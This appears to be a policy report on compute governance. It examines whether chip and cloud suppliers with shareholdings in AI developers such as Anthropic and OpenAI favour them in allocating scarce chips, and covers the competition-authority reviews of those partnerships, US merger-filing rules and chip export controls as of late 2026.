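| Supplier and developer | Stake | Gain from favouring the developer, per accelerator | As a share of the price |
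|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Anthropic | 0.91% | $182 | 0.5% |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | about 3.5% | $700 | 1.8% |
| Google, Anthropic | 13.4% | $2,680 | 6.7% |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 14.6% | $2,920 | 7.3% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | about 27% in late 2025 | $5,400 | 13.5% |

A rival could outbid OpenAI for one of Nvidia's accelerators by offering slightly more than $700 extra. Nvidia could also lose later sales if it diverted accelerators from the rival to OpenAI and the rival moved to another chipmaker in response. Losing one later sale for every 42 accelerators diverted would cost Nvidia more than it had gained.

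A small shareholding matters more if the supplier keeps its prices fixed and chooses which customers have to wait. A dozen customers may then be willing to pay the same price, and even a slight preference for one of them could determine who gets a whole data centre's worth of chips.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI models, which create a stronger conflict of interest than their shares do. Google keeps all the profit from an accelerator it uses for its Gemini models. If it rents the accelerator to Anthropic instead, it earns the $30,000 margin plus $2,680 through its shares, while renting to a developer in which it owns no shares would earn only the $30,000. The stake therefore makes Google somewhat more willing to supply Anthropic rather than keep the chip.

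### Shares in several rivals

A supplier has less reason to favour a developer it partly owns if it also owns shares in a rival. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and, if its first $15 billion bought shares at OpenAI's March valuation, about 1.8% of OpenAI. If $100 million of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would gain $14.6 million on one stake and lose $1.8 million on the other, a net gain of about $12.8 million. Nvidia's stakes are smaller and closer in size, so it would gain only about $2.6 million overall if the same amount moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Microsoft owns so little of Anthropic that its motive to favour OpenAI is almost unchanged.

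But a shareholder in both companies has less reason to want them to compete hard. A price war that cost each developer $100 million in profit would cost Amazon $16.4 million. Economists have long argued over whether such common ownership raises prices. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, objects that the empirical work is only loosely based on economic theory, and that economists have not settled how ownership translates into control. A shareholder without votes would have to restrain a developer by other means, such as the terms of a supply contract.

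Chip suppliers also have a strong interest in developers competing with each other. When developers cut prices, people use AI more and the developers need more chips. For a supplier that owns 3.5% of every developer, the margin on one more accelerator would offset its share of an $857,000 fall in the developers' combined profits. Nvidia's stakes therefore give it little reason to reduce competition for computing power, the kind that matters most for compute governance.

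### Who got the scarce chips?

When Nvidia announced its original OpenAI investment plan in September 2025, it promised to "make every customer a top priority, with or without any equity stake", according to 3DTested. Techzine's *Nvidia remains loyal to customers despite $100B deal with OpenAI* also reported the promise. The promise is hard to test because Nvidia's statement includes no delivery times or rule for dividing chips, and some customers have to wait when there are too few.

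The lawyer Shishene Jing argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Nvidia could offer lower prices, more chips or earlier delivery to the developers it partly owns. Jing worked on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI partnerships and owns Nvidia and Microsoft shares. Smaller developers could suffer most, including non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Jing acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, but claims that its legal duty to its shareholders would require it to. That claim is too strong, because directors have wide discretion over what serves shareholders, and refusing a customer often reduces profit.

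Jing's point about the law is more troubling, because a developer refused chips would find it hardest to win in court during a shortage, when favouritism costs the supplier least. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court held a monopolist liable for ending its cooperation with a competitor even though this reduced its own short-term profits. The court narrowed that rule in *Trinko* (2004), and a plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no reason except to harm competitors. During a shortage, Nvidia loses no profit by refusing one developer, because it can sell the same chip to another.

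The available figures on who owns AI chips show no obvious favouritism by Nvidia, as most of its scarce chips went to companies it held no known shares in. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were among the largest owners at the end of 2025. Nvidia supplied most of their AI computing power and has no known stake in any of them. According to Epoch AI, roughly another 15% of Nvidia's AI sales that year went to projects that foreign governments supported.

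But this is weak evidence of how Nvidia treats competing developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. An accelerator that Nvidia sells to Microsoft may run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, so its figures cannot show which developer benefited.

CoreWeave, a specialist cloud provider part-owned by Nvidia, is a more suggestive case. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more AI computing power than xAI by the end of 2025. Nvidia may have favoured CoreWeave because of its shares, but it would have a reason to help anyway, since Amazon and Google design chips that compete with Nvidia's and CoreWeave does not. CoreWeave could also have received a large allocation of chips because it ordered early and had electricity readily available.

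Anthropic's experience in 2026 is evidence against strong favouritism by its cloud shareholders. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but that first-quarter growth was running at a rate of 80-fold, which had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* lists the deals Anthropic had already made with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. These did not provide enough compute, and Anthropic bought data centre capacity from SpaceX, a competitor.

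Even a supplier that put Anthropic ahead of everyone else could have failed to meet demand that grew at eight times the planned rate. Google was short of capacity too. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power and, according to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants more. Some of that may be for cloud customers who need Nvidia's GPUs instead of Google's TPUs. Still, the owner of a quarter of the world's AI computing power would be unlikely to rent this much from a competitor if it had plenty to spare. The shortage explains much of Anthropic's difficulty, so the episode doesn't rule out a modest preference for or against Anthropic.

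### SpaceX supplies its rival

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is an extreme test of the theory, because SpaceX owns all of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. If suppliers allocated scarce computing power according to ownership, SpaceX would have kept it for xAI's Grok models.

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of delays in the connection to its other data centres and a mixture of chips. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), xAI kept using a newer site, Colossus II, to train Grok 5.

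Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). By June the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, so Anthropic was also renting GPUs where xAI trained its own model. The price is about $3,850 per GPU a month, so keeping a GPU for Grok would have been worthwhile for SpaceX only if it earned more than that.

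The simple test helps explain SpaceX's choice. With the earlier margin and profit figures, a supplier that owns all of a developer gains by refusing a rival only if more than 60% of the rival's business moves to its own developer. Grok would probably have gained much less than 60% of Claude's business, because Claude's customers could also move to OpenAI's or Google's models.

However, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this statement with both companies' later filings. If SpaceX was right, it would have lost little money by refusing Anthropic, and even a small gain for Grok could have made refusing worthwhile. Anthropic may have offered the best terms, since it could take a whole data centre at once.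 Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which may have made him more willing to help Anthropic. Neither motive involves owning shares in the customer.

SpaceX has since let other developers use its data centres. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. Nvidia has an interest on both sides of the deal because it makes SpaceX's GPUs and is an investor in Reflection.

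Jing is concerned that SpaceX, as Anthropic's supplier, might learn about Anthropic's training schedules and research priorities, use Anthropic's dependence to pressure it, or lose interest in competing with such a valuable customer. There is no public sign that SpaceX has passed secrets to xAI or deliberately provided poor service.

SpaceX can credibly threaten to end its deal with Anthropic, particularly while other customers are waiting for capacity. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice from about August 2026. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period. The larger agreements Anthropic disclosed in October, worth up to $120.5 billion, moved the earliest date for giving notice to early 2027. They gave Anthropic a few more months of security but made it more dependent on SpaceX.

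SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. Once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity, Anthropic's payments would make up roughly half of SpaceX's revenue if its other business stayed the same size. SpaceX would lose a lot by carrying out its threat unless it quickly found new tenants.

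The worry about competition has more support. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting to those two companies now provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine, and has warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. This fits Jing's prediction, although SpaceX might also have cut back on Grok because it was doing badly.

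If SpaceX owned shares in Anthropic, it would have more to lose by cutting Anthropic off, but also one more reason not to compete with it.

### What data would settle the question

The public record contains no clear case of a supplier favouring a developer because it owned shares in it. For Anthropic's cloud shareholders, the shortage of 2026 makes strong favouritism unlikely. The record contains almost no evidence either way about Nvidia, because outsiders can't see which developer's orders it filled first. The economics suggest that suppliers with stakes of the current size are unlikely to refuse outright to supply a developer, but that a slight preference during a shortage, which is the hardest kind to detect, is quite possible.

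Cape Fear Advisors found that Google and Amazon report their supply deals with Anthropic only within larger totals, so their accounts do not show whether Anthropic gets favourable treatment. Epoch AI cannot tell whether the large cloud companies use more of their AI chips for outside customers, for their own AI labs or for products such as search and advertising.

A proper test would need suppliers' records of every customer's orders, including each order's date, size, price, and promised and actual delivery dates. The records would also need to show when each customer's data centre had power, because a supplier can reasonably send chips first to a site that can use them. Cloud companies would have to provide the same information for capacity they kept for their own models.

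An investigator could compare a developer's waiting times for chips before and after a supplier buys its shares. Suppose the developer waited 30 weeks before the investment and 18 weeks afterwards, while similar customers' waits fell from 30 weeks to 24. General improvements in supply would explain 6 weeks of the developer's 12-week drop, leaving 6 weeks unexplained.

Even that would not prove favouritism, because suppliers tend to invest in developers that are about to grow, and these may also place larger or earlier orders. The investment and the chip purchase often belong to the same negotiation, so a developer may have accepted a lower price for its shares in exchange for faster delivery. Investigators would need the contracts and internal messages about who should be served first. They would also need a list of requests the supplier turned down, since delivery records would not include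 developers that never received an offer.

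## What have competition authorities found?

Competition authorities have not ruled in any published decision on whether a supplier's stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral harmed competition. The UK authority examined four such partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and concluded each time that it had no power to review the deal as a merger. US officials studied three of the same partnerships but did not judge whether they were legal.

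### How the UK decides whether a stake counts as a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first establishes whether a "relevant merger situation" exists, which would give it the power to review a deal. If one does, the CMA then asks whether the deal may substantially lessen competition.

To pass the first step, the investor must have gained some control over the other company. The lowest level, material influence, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest is full legal control, usually through a majority of votes. An investor that moves up a level creates a new merger situation, even if it has owned shares for years.

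The deal must also be large enough. In 2024, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act after the deal is complete and its main facts are known.

Material influence has no fixed shareholding threshold. The CMA considers votes, board seats, supply contracts and financial dependence together, so a supplier with no voting rights can have material influence if the developer depends on it heavily enough. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) reports that the CMA investigated five AI partnerships under these rules.

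| Partnership | Decision | Control | Size | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | no material influence | not decided | not assessed |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Sept 2024 | enough for a merger | large enough | no serious concern |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Sept 2024 | not decided | too small | not assessed |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | Nov 2024 | no material influence | turnover too small, market share not decided | not assessed |
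| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | material influence since 2019, but no increase | not decided | not assessed |

Only the Inflection case reached the second step, and it did not concern a minority stake. Microsoft had hired most of the start-up's staff and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

The CMA might also clear a minority stake that reached the second step. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* points out that in earlier minority shareholding cases, the CMA considered how much influence the shareholder had when it assessed the harm.

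### Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral was the easiest case. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral. Microsoft had no board seat or veto. Mistral had also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and sell its models there, but it got most of its computing power from other providers and could sell its models through Amazon as well. The CMA concluded that Mistral did not depend on Microsoft.

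Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was much larger. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes convertible into non-voting shares, and it was Anthropic's main cloud provider. It had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had the right to hear first if anyone tried to take control of Anthropic, and to have time to make a counteroffer. The full decision redacts this right.

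The CMA wrote that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. It closed the case without deciding whether they did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together had a 25% share of UK supply (CMA, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024).

Google held similar consultation rights, and this time the CMA did decide whether the investor had influence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) finds that Google did not. It notes that Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and that other investors, whose interests could differ from Google's, had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors.

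The CMA also read many internal documents. They showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. The documents are better evidence of independence than the contracts alone, although they might not record options that Anthropic avoided because it expected Google to object.

The rights were hard to discover. Google first obtained a side letter with Anthropic in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

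Anthropic would no longer be too small for UK merger review. The UK raised its turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It would exceed the threshold if only 0.4% of that came from British customers. The UK also added a test for powerful buyers. It covers companies with at least a third of a UK market and £350 million of UK turnover, provided the other company in the deal has a link to the UK.

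The remaining test is whether Google has enough control over Anthropic. The CMA's finding about Google applied to the partnership as it stood in November 2024, when Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic has since committed to spend more with Google than with Amazon, which suggests Google has more influence, but it has also added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers. If Google's $10 billion share purchase in November 2026 gave it enough control to meet the test, the CMA would normally have until about March 2027 to act.

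### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft admitted during the investigation.

This finding did not give the CMA jurisdiction, because the time limit for reviewing the 2019 investment had expired. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial products in the UK. It considered the partnership again in February 2023, just after Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and decided that the level of influence had not changed. By the end of 2023, it could review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

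The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's corporate governance but had sometimes used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. Until 2023, Microsoft also had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did so.

According to the internal documents, OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and Microsoft then had little direct contact with the board. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played important parts. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

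The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control over OpenAI's supply of computing power, although most of the examples are redacted. But it also gave great weight to a change in January 2025, only six weeks before the decision, that let OpenAI buy more capacity from other suppliers. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, but OpenAI's growing need for capacity gave both companies another reason to change them.

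Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also gave it some say over OpenAI's business. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with Microsoft. The collaboration did not happen. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, apparently without resistance from Microsoft, and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

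OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs, which the published text does not name. By then OpenAI was planning its restructuring and needed better terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power. But the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's statement alone, because the two companies' internal documents supported it.

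The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy, because OpenAI had found new investors and suppliers on its own. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said large technology companies had convinced the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator". The government wanted regulators to promote economic growth, and in January 2025 it had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business.

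Critics also pointed out that the decision came one day after the formal inquiry began, as the dates in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) confirm. The formal stage of the Google case took nearly four weeks, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). But the CMA had been collecting evidence on Microsoft for 15 months, so the length of the formal stage is a poor measure of how thorough it was. The critics' suspicion is hard to test because the law does not clearly distinguish a high degree of influence from control.

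For compute governance, the finding of influence matters more than the lack of jurisdiction. An authority that had access to both companies' internal documents found that a supplier with no board vote could affect a leading developer's commercial policy, partly through the supplier's control of computing power. The published examples concern business decisions, not model safety.

### What the US study found

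The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions and provide documents even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

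The staff found that the cloud companies had rights beyond their shares. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. A contract also barred one developer from releasing a new model itself before it was available on its partner's cloud. Such a clause affects when and where a model comes out, but it does not let the cloud company force a release.

The staff compared public figures for investments and cloud contracts. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment that came with the second half of the investment. Internal documents suggested that several of the cloud companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one had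 said publicly that its own were separate decisions.

The documents also showed why a cloud company might consider such a deal fairly safe. One company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the AI infrastructure it had built or use it itself. That option protects the company's spending on data centres, but not the value of its shares in the partner.

The most detailed findings concern the information that cloud companies get from their AI developer partners. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. Some cloud companies had access to details of their partners' models and training methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. At least one partnership also placed employees of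 one company inside the other.

A cloud company that knows a developer's computing needs in advance could warn regulators about an unusually large training run. The same knowledge can also help the company compete with the developer, which concerned the FTC staff.

The study also contains evidence about chip shortages. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the supply. This evidence supports the concern that large partnerships leave less capacity for small developers, but it does not show that shareholdings were the cause. A large customer with a long contract would have an advantage even if its supplier owned no shares in it.

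The FTC staff named three risks to watch: less access to computing power and skilled employees for other developers, higher costs for a developer that wants to change cloud provider, and the cloud companies' access to sensitive information. They did not claim that any of these had already harmed competition. Showing harm would have required evidence from rivals and customers, and the FTC had questioned only the five partners.

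Readers of the FTC's study often cannot tell which company a finding is about, because the agency removed names and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets. The study's figures also went out of date quickly. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was about 40 times the amount in the study, and its commitment to Amazon was more than 27 times the amount reported there.

The commissioners disagreed about the study's value. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publication because the documents revealed how the partnerships worked. But it called the chapter on possible risks speculation, and advised readers to skip it or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson was right that the evidence was narrow, though the staff had stated the same limits.

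Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* still described the study's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. The FTC has brought no publicly known case against any of the three partnerships.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the study, said on its release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs, according to an FTC press release. Lichtenberg reports that she spoke in November 2026 of "the deep kind of conflicts" in the Anthropic stakes, but by then she was giving her opinion as a former official. Anthropic acknowledges the conflicts, but neither its prospectus nor the FTC study shows that a supplier has acted on them.

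### Germany and the European Union

Germany's Federal Cartel Office had earlier reached much the same result as the CMA. It can review a stake that brings "competitively significant influence", a test similar to the UK's. In November 2023 it announced that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not require merger approval, because Microsoft had gained its influence in 2019, when OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany. The office said it would re-examine the partnership if Microsoft's influence increased.

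The European Commission applies a stricter test. It can review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains decisive influence, such as the power to veto the company's budget or business plan. In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI could be reviewed. That June its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said it could not, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The Commission continued to ask about exclusive terms in the two companies' contracts under its separate rules on anti-competitive agreements. ASML's 11% stake in Mistral would also fall outside EU merger review unless it came with rights that gave ASML decisive influence.

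### Why the United States may never receive a filing

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of many large deals before completing them, and usually to wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate. In 2026 the reporting requirement generally starts at about $134 million. Every supplier in Anthropic's November placement paid more than that, but whether an investment must be reported can depend more on its form than on its size.

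| What the investor buys | Must it file? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | no | Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic |
| Notes convertible into shares | not at purchase, and later only if they convert into voting shares | Amazon's notes from Anthropic |
| Up to 10% of the voting shares, purely as an investment | no | possibly TSMC or Micron in Anthropic |
| Other voting shares above the threshold | usually | possibly Microsoft in Anthropic |
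| Part of a limited liability company | only with a right to at least half its profits, or half its assets if it closes | investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm before October 2025 |

A share counts as a voting share only if its owner can vote for directors. Anthropic's Class N shares do not meet this test, even though Delaware law may give their owners a narrow vote on charter changes.

US officials could regard Class N shares as convertible because they can gain a vote when sold. Even then, Amazon and Google would not have to file when they acquired the shares, because the rules exempt convertible securities until they convert. They could therefore build stakes worth about $308 billion at the flotation price without notifying the agencies in advance. Anyone who later bought enough of the shares from them might have to file.

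They could hardly have done this with voting shares. The exemption for passive investors covers only those that do not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Officials consider nominating a director or competing with the company inconsistent with the exemption. Amazon and Google both sell models that rival Anthropic's, had rights to advise its management and now own more than 10% of its shares.

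Amazon therefore avoids a filing by forgoing votes that would make up only about 7% of Anthropic's general vote. That may not be why the shares are non-voting, since non-voting shares also help Anthropic's founders and trustees keep control.

The chip and memory makers' position is less certain because it depends on which class of share each bought in the placement. If they hold voting shares, TSMC and Micron could plausibly claim to be passive investors, since they do not make AI models. Microsoft would have trouble making that claim because it competes with Anthropic. Nvidia's claim would be debatable because it also develops models.

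Large technology companies completed many acquisitions without a merger filing even before the AI boom. The FTC study cites earlier research on 616 such acquisitions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019. Most were small, but 94 were above the size threshold and did not require a filing because of other conditions or exemptions.

A deal that is exempt from filing can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits buying any part of a company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and the government can sue years later. In the closest precedent, the chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors, one of its customers, between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was illegal because it had helped du Pont become General Motors' main supplier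 of paint.

In the du Pont case, the company's competitors were harmed because they lost the chance to sell to a very large customer. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that bought one supplier's chips because that supplier was a shareholder. The FTC study found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership partly because the partnership kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

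A case against Amazon or Google would be harder to win than the one against du Pont. Du Pont had votes and close ties to General Motors' board, while Anthropic buys chips from several competing suppliers. Section 7 also exempts investors who buy stock solely as an investment and do not use it to reduce competition. Consultation rights would weaken that defence, but the government would still have to show likely harm to competition.

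### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It exempts small companies and those whose competing sales are minor. The government does not have to prove that the shared director did any harm, because the law is meant to prevent competitors from coordinating or exchanging secrets. US officials also apply the ban when one company has a different representative on each board.

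OpenAI and Microsoft had such an overlap. The FTC study notes that one person sat on both boards for more than three years. That person, the investor Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether the overlap broke the law, because OpenAI's board governed a non-profit organisation and the company had few products that competed with Microsoft's until late 2022.

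Microsoft later had only an observer on OpenAI's board, and Section 8 mentions only directors and officers. In January 2025, however, the FTC and the Justice Department told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies could not use observers to evade the ban. They took no position on the facts of the case. Microsoft had already given up its observer seat in July 2024, while authorities were examining the partnership.

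The Section 8 ban has little effect on Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic but have no seats on its board, and Section 8 does not stop a competitor from owning shares, advising management or receiving confidential information under a contract. The ban would matter if a competing supplier demanded a board seat in return for more money, but a chip maker that did not sell competing models could still accept one.

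### The Justice Department and Nvidia

In 2026 the US Justice Department examined two Nvidia deals, neither of them a minority stake in a frontier AI developer. One was with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. The companies did not announce a price. Reports of it differ, but the most common figure is $20 billion.

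Stanciuc (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Officials opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced and have sent Nvidia a formal request for information. They could seek fines but are unlikely to try to reverse the deal.

Nvidia's defence is that the licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists. Stanciuc thinks this makes the case hard to prove, because the government would have to argue that a licence and a round of hiring worked like a merger. The UK accepted a similar argument in the Inflection case, but American courts would apply a different law.

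The other inquiry concerns Hugging Face, the website for sharing open AI models. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion in September 2026 and reported the purchase to investors in its results two months later. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the site to harm competitors. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open.

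At the end of October the department was still asking questions, and Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Because this is a full takeover, officials can assess its effect on competition without first establishing whether a small shareholder has influence. The CMA did not assess the effect on competition in any of its four cases about minority stakes.

### Have authorities reviewed the chip makers' stakes?

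No authority is known to have issued a merger decision on the stakes that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, ASML or the memory makers bought in OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral in 2025 and 2026. The CMA did mention that Nvidia had earlier bought some of the same Mistral bonds as Microsoft, apparently in a larger amount, but only to show that Microsoft was one of several investors.

Stan reports that a US Justice Department investigation, which began under President Biden, covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. The department has not said whether the investigation covers Nvidia's shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. France also has an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

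Officials could have reviewed some of the stakes without the public knowing, because US law keeps merger filings confidential. The FTC publishes a notice when it ends the waiting period early. A December 2025 notice showed that the US agencies had cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the chip maker Intel, a stake of about 4%. Without a notice, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the agencies cleared a supplier's stake in a developer, exempted it from filing or never looked at it.

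## Do the stakes change what suppliers want from export controls?

Nvidia loses sales when the United States restricts chip exports to China. Anthropic was arguing for tighter restrictions before Nvidia became a shareholder. In November 2025 Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so a later change in either company's position might show the stake's effect. Anthropic has kept criticising chip sales to China, and Nvidia kept defending them until a chip-smuggling scandal in late 2026.

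### How the controls work in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It mainly uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

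1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Exporting a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to China generally requires a US licence. The US government has changed which sales it allows several times.

| Date | Change for sales to China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS starts requiring licences for advanced AI chips |
| April 2025 | Nvidia also needs a licence for the H20, a slower chip it designed to stay within the rules |
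| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain slower chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 if the government receives 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS starts judging H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in data centres abroad |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue. Before the halt, the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

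The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns chips that never enter China. A Chinese developer can rent Nvidia GPUs in Singapore or Malaysia and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop developers from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or

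12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The licensing threshold is tiny compared with SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to companies covered by the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

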